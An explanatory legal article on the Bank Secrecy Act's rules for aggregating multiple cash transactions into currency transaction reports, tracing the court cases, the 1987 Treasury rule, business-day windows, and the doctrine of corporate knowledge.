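# Aggregation rules for multiple cash transactions under the Bank Secrecy Act

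## What must be reported, and why are cash transactions added together?

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks and other businesses in the United States must report large cash transactions to the government. Congress passed the act because it was worried about criminals laundering money through foreign bank accounts, and the act now underlies most American regulation against money laundering. Reports on cash are useful to investigators because they come early. Androphy (1990) explains in *Money Laundering* that a large amount of currency is conspicuous when somebody first brings it to a bank, and that the money becomes harder to trace with each later step.

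The Act requires reports that are highly useful to investigators but doesn't set a dollar threshold. It leaves the details to the Treasury, which set the threshold at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Treasury has never adjusted the figure for inflation. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering raising it as part of a review of the anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, as PYMNTS reported in *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

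The first of two reports is the currency transaction report (CTR), which a financial institution files when a person's cash in (currency the institution receives) or cash out (currency it pays out) exceeds $10,000 in one business day. Financial institutions here include banks, casinos, securities brokers and money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters. The institution verifies the identity of the conductor, the individual who physically carries out the transaction, and records details such as a name, an address and a taxpayer number. If the conductor is acting for someone else, the institution also collects details of that person or entity, the beneficiary. It files the report electronically with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act. Law enforcement agencies that have an agreement with FinCEN can search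 the reports.

Other businesses, from car dealers to law firms, file Form 8300 when they receive more than $10,000 in cash from one transaction or from related transactions. A payment of exactly $10,000 triggers neither report.

Only physical transfers of currency count toward a CTR. If a customer deposits a $50,000 cashier's check (a check that a bank draws on itself, usually in exchange for money paid over the counter), the bank that takes the deposit does not file a CTR. If someone bought the check with currency, the bank that sold it had to report the purchase. Many of the early court cases concern such purchases, because the buyer can then deposit the check without a CTR.

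Suppose a customer has $27,000 in banknotes. If she deposits it all at once, the bank files a CTR. But if the bank tests each transaction separately, she can easily avoid the report by making three deposits of $9,000 at different teller windows the same morning. A threshold on single transactions therefore misses nearly everyone who has a reason to avoid a report, while still catching the shopkeeper who deposits a good week's takings and has no such reason. Aggregation prevents this kind of avoidance by treating several transactions as one when testing whether they pass the threshold. The bank adds the three deposits together and files one CTR for $27,000.

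### Four choices in every aggregation rule

An aggregation rule must specify which transactions an institution adds together, over what period, and for which person, as well as what the institution must know before it has to add them. Variations on the example show why each part is needed. The customer might deposit $9,000 in the morning and withdraw $9,000 in the afternoon. She might bring the last $9,000 the next day, or send her brother with it. The tellers might also serve her without ever learning of each other's transactions.

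An institution that files CTRs totals cash in and cash out separately and never nets one against the other. A customer who deposits $9,000 and withdraws $9,000 therefore does not reach the threshold for either total. The totals include transactions at all of the institution's domestic branches. A business that files Form 8300 counts only the cash it receives in one transaction or in related transactions.

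The aggregation window is the period over which transactions are added together. For a CTR, it is one business day, so a deposit the next morning starts a new count. For Form 8300, payments between the same payer and recipient within 24 hours are always added together, and connected payments can count together for up to twelve months.

It matters whose transactions are added together because the person who carries the cash may not own it. The CTR rule covers transactions "by or on behalf of" a person, so a deposit the brother makes for the customer counts toward her total. The Form 8300 rule links payments by who pays and by the deal the money is for.

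The last condition for aggregation is knowledge. A bank must aggregate transactions only if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person. A business that files Form 8300 must add together payments made more than 24 hours apart if it knows, or has reason to know, that they are connected. This duty is wider than the bank's because a business can have reason to know something that nobody there has noticed.

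For the CTR, section 1010.313 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires an institution other than a casino to treat multiple currency transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they result in either cash in or cash out of more than $10,000 during one business day. Under a separate paragraph, the institution includes its domestic branches and any facility, wherever it is, that keeps records of the domestic offices' transactions.

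The choices also limit one another. Requiring a total across all branches achieves nothing if no employee or computer system connects the branches. A long aggregation window achieves little if the business keeps no record of who paid. Most disputes about aggregation since the 1970s have concerned such combinations, and the earliest concerned whether banks had to add transactions together at all.

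### An instruction on the back of a form

The regulation that banks followed in the 1970s did not tell them to add transactions together. It required a report of each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other transfer that involved "a transaction in currency of more than $10,000", and it defined a transaction in currency as a physical transfer of currency from one person to another. The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Thompson* (1979) quotes both provisions. (The circuits are regional federal courts of appeals whose rulings do not bind one another, so the same conduct can be a crime in Florida and lawful in Massachusetts until Congress or the Supreme Court resolves the conflict.) The regulation also defined a financial institution as "each agency, branch, or office" of a bank. Read literally, this made every branch a separate institution that counted only its own transactions.

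Treasury knew by 1975 that its regulations had flaws, and in 1977 the Secretary promised a congressional committee that he would revise them. Treasury published a proposal in September 1979 and put revised regulations into effect in July 1980. In July 1981, the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, reported that the revised regulations still did not deal with multiple transactions. The First Circuit (1985), the federal appeals court in Boston, drew on that report when it recounted this history in *United States v. Anzalone*.

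Treasury instead changed the form. The CTR was then Form 4789, which went to the Internal Revenue Service. From 1980, its instructions asked institutions to treat multiple transactions by or for any person as a single transaction when they came to more than $10,000 in one day, "if the financial institution is aware of them". This instruction already contained most of the later rule: the one-day window, the person for whom the transaction is made, and the condition about what the bank knows. It did not specify whether to total deposits and withdrawals together or separately. Banks apparently followed the instruction voluntarily, as the First Circuit noted, but whether they were legally required to was a separate question.

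The Act allowed Treasury to require reports from customers as well as financial institutions, but Treasury required them only from the institutions. When a customer split up his cash and the bank filed no report, prosecutors usually charged the customer with causing the bank's failure to report, conspiring to bring it about, or concealing a material fact from the government. The first charge, at least, depended on the bank having failed in a duty to report. In a series of criminal appeals by money launderers and their helpers, courts therefore had to decide whether a bank was obliged to add the transactions together.

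*Thompson* was the easy case because the cash changed hands all at once, so the court did not have to add separate transactions together. George Thompson, the chairman of a bank in Fort Worth, lent $45,000 to a customer who spent it on cocaine. Thompson wrote the loan as five $9,000 notes with different maturity dates, which he admitted doing to avoid a CTR, but he handed over the whole sum in cash at one time. He argued that he was free to arrange one transaction as several, as a taxpayer may arrange his affairs to reduce his tax. The Fifth Circuit rejected the comparison. It reasoned that a taxpayer who plans well stays outside the activity that the tax covers, whereas Thompson had done exactly what the regulation covered, since $45,000 had physically passed from the bank to one borrower on one day, however the loan was documented.

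*Anzalone* was harder because the cash did change hands in parts. On November 13, 1980, the defendant bought three cashier's checks of $8,500 each from the Haymarket Cooperative Bank in Boston, one at its East Boston branch and two from different tellers at another branch. Between November 18 and December 1, he bought nine more, totaling $75,000, on separate dates. The government treated the purchases as one structured transaction and did not charge the bank.

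The First Circuit threw out the convictions. It reasoned that courts read criminal laws strictly so that people have fair warning of what will send them to prison, and that nothing in the Act, the regulations or their legislative history indicated to customers that splitting a sum was illegal. In the court's view, the government had caused the confusion and could fix it by writing a clear rule. The court added in a footnote that Form 4789 did not bind financial institutions because it was not part of the Code of Federal Regulations, and that there was no evidence customers knew what was printed on it.

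One judge agreed with the result but disagreed about the form, because he thought Treasury was entitled to put instructions on it. In his view, the bank, strictly speaking, knew of all three purchases on November 13 and was clearly in violation. He saw purchases on separate days differently, and thought it odd that a customer who bought one check on Monday and another on Tuesday should go to jail for not buying both on Monday. The later aggregation rule made the same distinction between splitting transactions within a day and splitting them across days.

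The Ninth Circuit addressed the form most fully in *United States v. Reinis* (1986). Ruben Reinis ran a money laundering operation in which he and his agents bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. On ten different days, their purchases from a single bank totaled more than $10,000. The government relied on the form's instruction to add such purchases together, but the court held that the instruction had no legal force. Treasury had not issued Form 4789 under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule can bind anyone. Criminal penalties for failing to report applied only to violations of a regulation. The bank therefore broke no law by not adding the purchases together, so Reinis could not be guilty of helping it, conspiring with others or concealing anything.

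In the same year, the Eleventh Circuit upheld convictions for very similar conduct in *United States v. Giancola* (1986). Francis Giancola and Charles Pifer had bought $88,740 worth of cashier's checks over two days in October 1983 and $179,122 worth of money orders over two days in June 1984 from 32 banks, savings institutions and branches, partly under false names. On some of those days, their purchases at different branches of one bank totaled more than $10,000. They pointed to the regulation's definition, which treated each branch as a separate institution. The majority answered that the Act defines a financial institution as a bank, that a regulation cannot contradict the statute, and that a bank must therefore file a CTR for same-day purchases by one person, or by partners, across its branches. The majority did not rely on the form instruction. It also did not discuss how a bank was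 supposed to connect purchases at separate branches by people who gave false names, which is a considerable gap in an opinion that holds the bank had a duty to file.

Even this court set limits on adding transactions together. Prosecutors had argued that anyone who divides cash among any number of institutions, over any period, to prevent a report is guilty. The majority called that overbroad, relying on the Eleventh Circuit's earlier decision in *United States v. Denemark* (1986), where the court had refused to treat 14 cash transactions at 14 different banks as one. Judge Hill, dissenting in *Giancola*, would not have combined transactions at separate branches either. He agreed that the country ought to know about large cash dealings, but he thought the regulations did not give the defendants clear notice and that acting against the government's wishes was not in itself a crime.

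The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hayes* (1987), which concerned events of 1983 and 1984, clarified how far the refusal to add transactions together went. Thomas Hayes gave a bank vice-president a brown bag containing $113,500. They spent several hours counting the money, and the banker then turned it into twelve cashier's checks of under $10,000 each, with false names for the buyers. On two later occasions the banker collected $28,500 and $20,000, already sorted into piles. Hayes relied on *Reinis* but lost because the bank's own officer had received more than $10,000 at once and had helped to divide it, so there was again no need to aggregate. In *Reinis*, by contrast, the banker knew at most that the same person had made several small purchases at more than one branch on the same day.

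In January 1988, the Solicitor General's Supreme Court brief in *Florez v. United States* grouped the appeals courts by whether a customer could be guilty of causing a bank's failure to report. The courts looked about evenly divided. The brief listed the Second, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits in favor of liability, with *Thompson* in support, and the First, Seventh, Eighth and Ninth against. Androphy, however, wrote that courts generally refused to aggregate. That is a different question, because a court could find that a customer could be guilty, as the Fifth Circuit did, without adding transactions together. On whether banks had to add transactions together, the government's position was weaker than the brief's tally suggests. Its weakest support was a printed form that no one had been invited to comment on.

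### The rule of April 1987

Treasury followed the judges' direction and, on August 25, 1986, published a proposal to write the instruction into the regulations, as one of about twenty changes to the Bank Secrecy Act rules. In October 1986, while the proposal was pending, Congress addressed customers' conduct by making structuring, the arranging of transactions to evade a report, a crime in its own right. The new law settled most of what the appeals courts had disagreed about, but it did not specify when a bank had to add transactions together.

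Treasury received over 300 comments from individuals and financial institutions. It summarised them when it issued the final rule on April 8, 1987, in a text reprinted in *Notice To Members 87-51* (1987) from NASD, the securities brokers' own regulatory body. Many commenters complained in general terms about burden and cost. Several argued that the package was a "major rule" under the executive order then in force, which would have required Treasury to formally analyse its economic effects. They predicted high operating and implementation costs that consumers would pay. Treasury replied that many of these comments offered no substantial evidence, and that any cost would fall far below the order's $100 million threshold.

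The proposal that drew the most frequent objections concerned records and reports of cash purchases of more than $3,000 in monetary instruments, such as cashier's checks. It was unrelated to adding up a day's cash, and Treasury removed it from the final rule for further study.

Most of the comments expressed concern about aggregation. Commenters repeatedly asked what it meant for a bank to be "aware" of several transactions, and how far banks would have to adopt or buy new systems if their existing ones could not capture the data. A bank that had always recorded each teller's transactions separately might have no way to match a deposit at one branch with a deposit at another.

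On the first point, Treasury changed "is aware" to "has knowledge" and defined the new term, but the scope of that definition became the next subject of dispute. On the second, it conceded almost everything. It stated that nothing in the rule would require an institution to buy computer hardware or software. A bank whose existing system already gave its staff information on transactions that might need to be added together had to use that system, but it did not have to buy improvements. Treasury only urged institutions to consider the ability to aggregate when they next bought a system.

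The amendment took effect on May 8, 1987. Treasury could fairly say that it had mostly codified an existing instruction. The concession on systems probably made the rule easier for the industry to accept, but it also made a bank's reporting duty depend on its computers. Two banks with identical customers could owe different numbers of reports, depending on which transactions their systems could match, and a bank that followed Treasury's advice to buy a better system had to report more.

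## What does a bank add up in one business day?

Treasury's rule on adding transactions together is now 31 CFR 1010.313, *Aggregation*. Its first paragraph defines which offices count as one institution, and its second sets the dollar total, the one-business-day period and the knowledge requirement. Institutions filed about 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in 2025, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2026), so small details of wording in these paragraphs affect many filings.

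For a person *p* and a business day *d*, let *In(p, d)* be all the currency a bank receives in transactions that it knows to be by or on behalf of *p*, and let *Out(p, d)* be all the currency it pays out in such transactions. The bank must file a CTR if

*In(p, d)* > $10,000 or *Out(p, d)* > $10,000.

Both totals include transactions at all the bank's domestic branches and in all the accounts involved. A single $12,000 deposit meets the aggregation test by itself, and a separate section of the regulations requires a report on it anyway. Aggregation still affects what that report contains. In FinCEN's 1992 ruling *How should a financial institution complete a CTR*, a woman deposits $3,000 and her husband deposits $12,000 later the same day. His deposit requires a report regardless of hers, but the bank has to report both transactions.

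### Cash in and cash out

Any physical transfer of currency to or from the bank counts, whether or not it touches an account. FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that federal bank examiners work from, gives a list that is not meant to be complete:

- deposits and withdrawals, including those at ATMs
- exchanges of one denomination for another
- loan payments
- cash put into individual retirement accounts or certificates of deposit
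- money transfers and monetary instruments, such as cashier's checks, that the customer pays for in currency
- currency loaded onto prepaid cards and similar products, or taken off them
- certain armored-car deliveries and pick-ups

The form's filing instructions, FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Currency Transaction Report (BSA-CTR)* (2017), also list some kinds of cash that the bank pays out, such as cashed checks and cash advances on credit. Foreign banknotes count too, and the bank converts them to dollars at that business day's exchange rate, from a source of its choice.

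All of these go into the same two totals. FinCEN (2019) gives the example of a customer who deposits $8,345.18 and makes a loan payment of $2,345.43 on the same day. Cash in totals $10,690.61, so the bank files a report. (Amounts on the form are rounded up to whole dollars, and FinCEN accepts that two totals on the same report can differ by a dollar depending on whether the bank rounds before or after adding.) The bank also adds together deposits to different accounts. In one case from the 1992 ruling, a man deposits $7,000, then returns later and gives the same teller $5,000 for a different account. The teller realizes that the two deposits exceed $10,000 and prepares a CTR.

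If the bank could net the two totals, a customer could bring in $30,000 in small bills over the day, take out $25,000 in hundreds, and show a net deposit of only $5,000. Exchanges of currency are less obvious. When a customer swaps $5,000 for euros, currency moves both ways across the counter, so the bank adds the exchange to cash in and again to cash out. The FinCEN instructions work through four cases:

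| Deposit | Withdrawal | Exchange | Cash in | Cash out | Totals on the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | $3,000 | none | $11,000 | $3,000 | Cash in only |
| $11,000 | $12,000 | none | $11,000 | $12,000 | Both |
| $6,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 | $9,000 | Cash in only |
| $6,000 | $7,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 | $12,000 | Both |

In the third case, no single transaction comes near the threshold, and apart from the exchange, the customer deposited only $6,000. A bank leaves a total of $10,000 or less off the report even if it reports the other total, so in the first case an investigator who reads the report learns that $11,000 went in but not that $3,000 came out.

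### All branches as one bank

The definition that caused so much trouble in the 1980s is still in the *General definitions* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which treat each agent, agency, branch or office as a financial institution. Section 1010.313 overrides it for domestic branches when a bank adds up cash transactions for a currency transaction report (CTR). Domestic branches are those doing business within the United States, so the total includes a branch in Ohio but not one in London. Record-keeping facilities count as part of the institution even when they are abroad, so a bank cannot put its records outside the rule by moving them.

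Suppose a customer deposits $4,000 at one branch in the morning, $3,500 at one of the bank's ATMs at lunchtime and $3,000 at another branch in the afternoon. She also withdraws $6,000. If the bank knows that all four transactions are hers, the totals are:

*In* = $4,000 + $3,500 + $3,000 = $10,500

*Out* = $6,000

The bank files a CTR reporting $10,500 in cash deposits and leaves out the withdrawal. If it had subtracted the withdrawal from the deposits, it would have gotten $4,500 and filed nothing. It would also have filed nothing if it had missed any one of the three deposits, because no two of them add up to more than $10,000.

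On the CTR, the bank lists each location where the cash came in and the amount received there, for up to 999 locations. Under the instructions, an ATM counts as a location just as a branch does, but the ATM's owner is responsible for reporting transactions made there. If the ATM in the example belonged to a different bank, the customer's own bank would count $7,000 and the ATM's owner would count $3,500, so neither would file.

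Because of aggregation, a bank also often discovers a reportable total after the people who brought the cash have left. The tellers didn't ask for identification because no single deposit required it. In an example from FinCEN, one account receives four deposits that are each under $10,000 but together exceed it. Two are made through the night depository at the main office and two at teller windows in two other branches. The bank must report four transactions at three locations. If the tellers remember who came to their windows, the bank can look up those people's details in its records. It reports whatever it finds after a reasonable effort.

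Suppose a restaurant's account receives four cash deposits of $3,000 in one day, at least one of them at a teller window, and the bank identifies none of the people who made them. Under the FinCEN guidance, the bank names the restaurant on the current form and checks the "Aggregated transactions" box. If the teller who takes the fourth deposit notices that it brings the restaurant's total above $10,000 and identifies the person making it, the bank names that person too and leaves the box blank. The bank has 15 calendar days to file, which gives it time to find totals that no teller noticed.

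Armored cars have needed separate rulings because their guards carry other people's money. A carrier hired by the bank acts as the bank's agent. An old FinCEN ruling, once numbered 88-5, therefore requires the bank to report currency that its carrier receives from a customer, and to add up multiple handovers if the bank knows about them.

If the customer or a third party hired the carrier, the bank adds the carrier's deliveries to that customer's other cash for the day. Until 2013 it had to keep a second total for each armored-car employee. A guard who brought in $2,000 for each of six shops would have triggered a report on $12,000 that named all six. Banks told FinCEN that they struggled to work out within 15 days who had hired a carrier for a given delivery. The carriers reported that drivers were often reluctant to hand over personal details, which raised security concerns. FinCEN (2013)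 thought that each reason alone might not justify an exception but that together they did. For carriers hired by customers or third parties, banks now total the cash by customer only, so the six shops produce no report unless one of them passes $10,000 that day.

### Two agents of one money transmitter

Section 1010.313 mentions branches but not agents. This matters for money transmitters, which may take in customers' cash through agents. Someone emailed FinCEN in July 2002 to ask about agents, and the reply became Ruling 2003-1, *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003).

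A customer gives Agent A $7,000 in cash to send to a named individual. On the same day, the customer gives Agent B another $7,000 for the same individual. Neither agent knows about the other's transaction. Both agents work for one state-licensed money transmitter, which the ruling calls the Licensee, and the Licensee knows about both transactions.

FinCEN answered that the two payments count as one transaction of more than $10,000. It reasoned that a financial institution includes all of its agents and branches under the Bank Secrecy Act regulations, so the Licensee had received $14,000 from one customer in one day, and it knew this. The email also asked which of the three businesses had to file. FinCEN answered that the Licensee did, because it knew the combined total. Each agent knew only of a $7,000 payment, which is not reportable.

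The last question was whether sending the money to two people would change the answer. It would not, because the customer still hands over $14,000, which requires a CTR for cash in. The number of recipients matters only for cash out. If one recipient collects the whole $14,000 in cash from an agent, that agent must file a CTR for cash out. If two recipients collect $7,000 each, neither has received enough to require a report, assuming that they are not both collecting for the same person. FinCEN added that the Licensee and its agents must keep watching for suspicious activity in any case.

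The ruling makes practical sense. If each agent's transactions were counted separately, a transmitter with a hundred agents could take $10,000 from the same customer at every one of them and never file. But FinCEN's legal reasoning is weak. To justify treating all the agents as one institution, it cited the definition of a financial institution, which on its face makes each agent a separate institution. The result also depends heavily on the email's statement that the Licensee knew of both payments. If the Licensee had not connected them, nobody would have had to file for cash in.

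### Where one day ends

A bank's business day is the day on which it routinely posts a particular transaction to the customer's account, as normally communicated to its depositors. It need not run from midnight to midnight. If a bank tells customers that it posts anything it receives after 4 p.m. on the following day, a deposit at 4:30 p.m. on Tuesday counts toward Wednesday's total. A bank with a later cutoff may count the same deposit on Tuesday.

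Section 1010.313(b) requires a bank to treat deposits made at night or over a weekend or holiday as if it had received them on the next business day. If a customer deposits $6,000 in cash on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday, the bank counts both toward Monday's total of $11,000 and files a CTR. If Monday is a holiday, the bank counts both toward Tuesday's total, along with any cash the customer deposits that day. Over a long weekend, one business day can therefore include deposits made from Friday night to Tuesday afternoon.

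Deposits made less than 24 hours apart can also count toward different business days. If the customer deposits $6,000 at noon on Friday and $5,000 on Saturday morning, the bank counts the first on Friday and the second on Monday, so neither day's total passes $10,000. In the earlier example with two branches and an ATM, if the customer had used the ATM late that night, the bank would have counted $7,000 on one day and $3,500 on the next, and it would not have filed a report.

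The sentence about nights and weekends covers only deposits, so for a Sunday ATM withdrawal the bank must use the day it posts the transaction, which will often be Monday anyway. The wording is less clear for a bank that opens on Saturdays and posts Saturday deposits the same day. The definition makes Saturday a business day for that bank, but the sentence on weekend deposits has no exception for such banks and, read literally, still moves the deposit to Monday.

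### Other institutions' days

FinCEN uses the calendar day for CTRs filed by institutions other than banks and casinos, such as money transmitters and check cashers. A transmitter's agent in an all-night shop therefore starts a new count at midnight.

Casinos have their own rule, in a separate *Aggregation* section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The $10,000 threshold and the separate totals for cash in and cash out are the same, but a casino adds up transactions over a gaming day, which is the normal business day it uses for its business, accounting and tax records. Suppose a casino closes its books at 6 a.m., and a gambler buys $6,000 of chips at 10 p.m. and another $5,000 at 2 a.m. Both purchases fall in the same gaming day, though on different calendar dates. If the casino knows that the same person made both, it files a CTR for $11,000.

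Casinos also leave some cash out of their totals. They don't report slot machine jackpots. They also don't report banknotes that a player feeds into machines in several transactions, unless they know that these add up to a reportable amount. If a player bets with banknotes at a table, wins and bets the same notes again without leaving the game, the casino counts them only once, plus any increase in the bet. A casino's total doesn't include its hotel's cash, and the hotel reports large cash receipts on Form 8300.

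The United States Postal Service is a money services business, except when it sells stamps. Section 1010.313 sets its aggregation period as "any one day", without the word "business". The plain reading is a calendar day. A definition based on posting transactions to depositors' accounts would be of little use for money orders sold over the counter. Under the form's instructions, separate rules apply to the Postal Service.

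A customer's attempt to avoid a CTR does not lengthen any of these windows, so the bank does not add together deposits that a customer spreads over a week, even if spreading them was structuring. By contrast, the report on carrying currency into or out of the country covers more than $10,000 that a person transports "at one time", which normally means on one calendar day. If the person spreads the money over several days to evade that report, the Code of Federal Regulations treats those days as one time as well.

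### Cash purchases from $3,000

A lower threshold also applies to people who buy monetary instruments with currency. Treasury had dropped its proposal to require records of these purchases from the 1987 rule, but Congress added the requirement to the Bank Secrecy Act, and Treasury issued the regulation in May 1990. According to the Federal Register (1994), the regulation was meant to deter and detect people who evade reports by buying several instruments for less than $10,000 each.

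The rule applies to bank checks, cashier's checks, money orders and traveler's checks that an individual buys with $3,000 to $10,000 in currency, inclusive. The bank must verify the buyer's identity and record the date, the type and serial number of each instrument, and the amounts. If the buyer has no deposit account there, the bank also needs an address, a date of birth and a Social Security or alien identification number. The bank keeps this record for five years and provides it only if the Treasury asks. For purchases above $10,000 in currency, the bank files a CTR instead.

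Under FFIEC's *Purchase and Sale of Certain Monetary Instruments Recordkeeping*, purchases that a customer makes at the same time count as one, even if the instruments are of different types. A $1,800 cashier's check and $1,500 in money orders bought together are therefore a $3,300 purchase that the bank must record. If the customer buys the check in the morning and the money orders in the afternoon, the bank adds them together only if an individual employee, director, officer or partner knows of both purchases. This condition is narrower than the one for a CTR, where information in the bank's computer system can be enough.

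The $3,000 recordkeeping rule still applies when a customer deposits cash into an account and then buys the check from the balance, as some banks require their account holders to do. For larger sums, FinCEN has the bank treat the deposit and purchase as one transaction. If a customer deposits $15,000 in cash and uses it to buy a cashier's check, the bank reports $15,000 on the CTR under purchases of negotiable instruments. This avoids counting the money twice and lets investigators see how the customer used the cash.

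The defendant in *Anzalone* would face both counts today. The bank would have to file a CTR for the three cashier's checks of November 13 if it knew that one person had bought them all. The nine later checks averaged more than $8,000 each, so the bank would have to identify him and keep a record each time, but it would not have to add together purchases made on different days.

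## When does an institution know that transactions belong together?

In *Anzalone*, three tellers each sold the defendant a cashier's check on November 13, and each knew of only one purchase. Whether the bank would have to report the three purchases together today depends on whose knowledge counts as the bank's.

Section 1010.313 does not define "has knowledge", but Treasury did in the explanation it published with the 1987 rule, which NASD reprinted. An institution has knowledge if a partner, director, officer or employee has it, or if it is available from "any existing system" that lets the institution aggregate. A bank therefore knows if an officer going through the day's sales slips sees the same buyer on three of them, or if its computer lists purchases by customer. A bank with no such employee and no such system does not know, and it doesn't have to file.

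Treasury had replaced "is aware" with "has knowledge" to make the requirement clearer, but didn't explain why the new words were clearer. It adopted the criminal courts' interpretation of knowledge, including how to treat a defendant who deliberately avoids finding out. The new wording was probably clearer because the courts had already worked out that interpretation.

Commenters also asked about ATMs and night depositories, where no employee sees the customer. Treasury answered that the duty can arise later, when a teller processes the deposits. If the teller then knows, or the system shows, that the deposits add up to a reportable total, the bank must file.

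### Deliberate ignorance

Under Treasury's rule, an institution counts as knowing that transactions belong together if it suspects someone of structuring and avoids asking about it. Treasury took this rule from *United States v. Jewell*, a 1976 Ninth Circuit decision about a man who drove across the Mexican border with marijuana in a hidden compartment. Under *Jewell*, a person who becomes suspicious but avoids asking questions in order to remain ignorant counts as knowing. Lawyers call this willful blindness.

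Willful blindness counts as knowledge, but it requires an actual suspicion. Suppose a teller takes a $9,500 deposit and then sees the customer join another line with a second envelope. If she suspects that he is splitting a larger sum and looks away to avoid filling out a form, the bank is deemed to know that the transactions belong together. The bank is not deemed to know if she is busy and never notices him join the other line, even if a more careful teller would have.

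Treasury addressed the subject again in a January 1989 rule, which appears in the Office of Regulatory Activities' *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989), a bulletin for savings institutions. Many commenters had asked how a bank should find out that a customer was acting for someone else. Treasury recommended that tellers ask, and said it was considering whether to require this. A bank could rely on the answer unless it knew the answer was wrong.

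Treasury also assured banks that they didn't need a separate system to track cash across several days. But if a bank suspects structuring because of something its employees noticed or its computer flagged, it should search its records for reportable transactions. A bank deceived by a customer is not guilty of assisting in structuring if it finds nothing "after diligent use of its manual or automated aggregation systems". Diligent use is a stricter standard than the one in the 1987 explanation, which required banks to use their existing systems but didn't specify how carefully. The mention of manual systems also suggests that a bank could not ignore a comparison of paper records just because no computer was involved.

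### The Bank of New England's good customer

In June 1987, a month after the aggregation rule took effect, the First Circuit decided *United States v. Bank of New England* (Bownes, 1987), the case lawyers most often cite on what a corporation knows.

James McDonough regularly withdrew large sums from corporate accounts at the bank's Prudential branch in Boston. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he asked for blank counter checks, made them payable to cash for amounts between $5,000 and $9,000, and gave two to four of them to a teller together. The teller handed him all the money at once, always more than $10,000. The bank recorded each check as a separate item and filed no CTRs on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. Time's *My, What a Friendly Customer* put the unreported withdrawals in the indictment at $817,200. It also reported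 that authorities alleged McDonough had given a head teller envelopes of cash and brought the branch so much wine at Christmas that employees distributed it on a cart.

The indictment of October 1985 charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers. It also contained 36 counts of willfully failing to file, but five were dropped because McDonough had taken cashier's checks instead of currency on those occasions. The judge directed an acquittal on a conspiracy charge. The jury acquitted McDonough and both head tellers, and convicted the bank on the remaining 31 counts.

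The First Circuit could uphold the convictions without adding any transactions together because, as in *Thompson*, each withdrawal was a single physical transfer of more than $10,000, however many checks McDonough used. The court called the new aggregation rule irrelevant to the case. The harder issue was the bank's state of mind. Failing to file was a crime only if it was willful, so the government had to prove that the bank knew about the reporting requirement and specifically intended to violate it.

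The trial judge had instructed the jury that the bank knew anything a single employee knew within the scope of his job. It also knew the total of what its employees knew, so if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The jury could find that the bank acted willfully if either an employee had willfully failed to file or the bank as an organization had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. To judge its indifference, the jury could look at how the bank informed its employees of the law and checked that they followed it.

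The bank argued that these instructions allowed a jury to convict it merely for having poor internal communications, which would be negligence. The First Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that corporations divide knowledge among their employees, and that a corporation can't claim innocence on the ground that no single employee knew everything. The court considered the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a large bank.

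The evidence on what the bank knew was strong even without pooling employees' knowledge. In May 1983, a project coordinator had sent branch managers and head tellers a memo about reporting multiple transactions that totaled more than $10,000 in a day. A bank auditor had discussed the same duty with both head tellers. A former teller testified that one of them knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, but once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Employees also speculated that he was a bookie and suspected him of avoiding reports.

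Each failure to file was a felony because it was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The maximum fine was $500,000 per felony, or $15.5 million for all 31, and the court noted that the actual fine was far lower. According to Zagaris (1988), in *Bank of New England Fined for Violations of Bank Secrecy Act*, the bank also paid Treasury a civil penalty of $31,000, or $1,000 for each missing report.

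### Can a bank know a total that nobody has added up?

The jury instruction in *Bank of New England* pooled employees' knowledge of the law, but it did not need to pool their knowledge of the customer, because a single teller handled each withdrawal from start to finish. The case is therefore weaker support than it first appears for the idea that a bank knows a total no employee has seen.

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, considers a bank whose employees each know one relevant fact. One teller knows that a customer withdrew $5,500. A teller at another branch also knows that a customer withdrew $5,500, but not that it was the same person. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash totals above $10,000. If the bank's knowledge is only the sum of these facts, it doesn't know that it has to file, since someone has to put the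 facts together and do the arithmetic. Diamantis argues that courts applying the collective knowledge doctrine attribute the conclusion to the corporation anyway, without noticing that they have gone beyond combining what employees know. They also have no principle for where to stop, because an unlimited number of conclusions follow from any set of facts.

He proposes asking how much it would have cost the corporation to build a system that reached the conclusion, and how common such systems are among its peers. In the case of the two tellers, this test would probably count against most banks today, because modern banking systems routinely add up an account's withdrawals across branches. The test would also largely undo Treasury's 1987 assurance that no bank had to buy a new system, since a bank could be deemed to know whatever its competitors' computers would have found.

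Other critics have repeated the Bank of New England's complaint that the doctrine turns negligence into a crime. The doctrine's defenders worry more about companies that deliberately avoid knowing. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article from the University of Chicago's law review, points out that without such a doctrine, managers could divide employees into units so that nobody had all the information. Diamantis (2019) similarly argues in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that a corporation liable only for what a single employee knows has a reason to keep each employee from knowing too much.

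Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) write in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that the doctrine has had limited practical effect. They read *Bank of New England* as resting on the head teller's willful failure to file, which the law attributes to her employer. The verdicts fit this reading poorly, because the jury acquitted both head tellers of aiding the failure to file. It may instead have convicted the bank for flagrant indifference.

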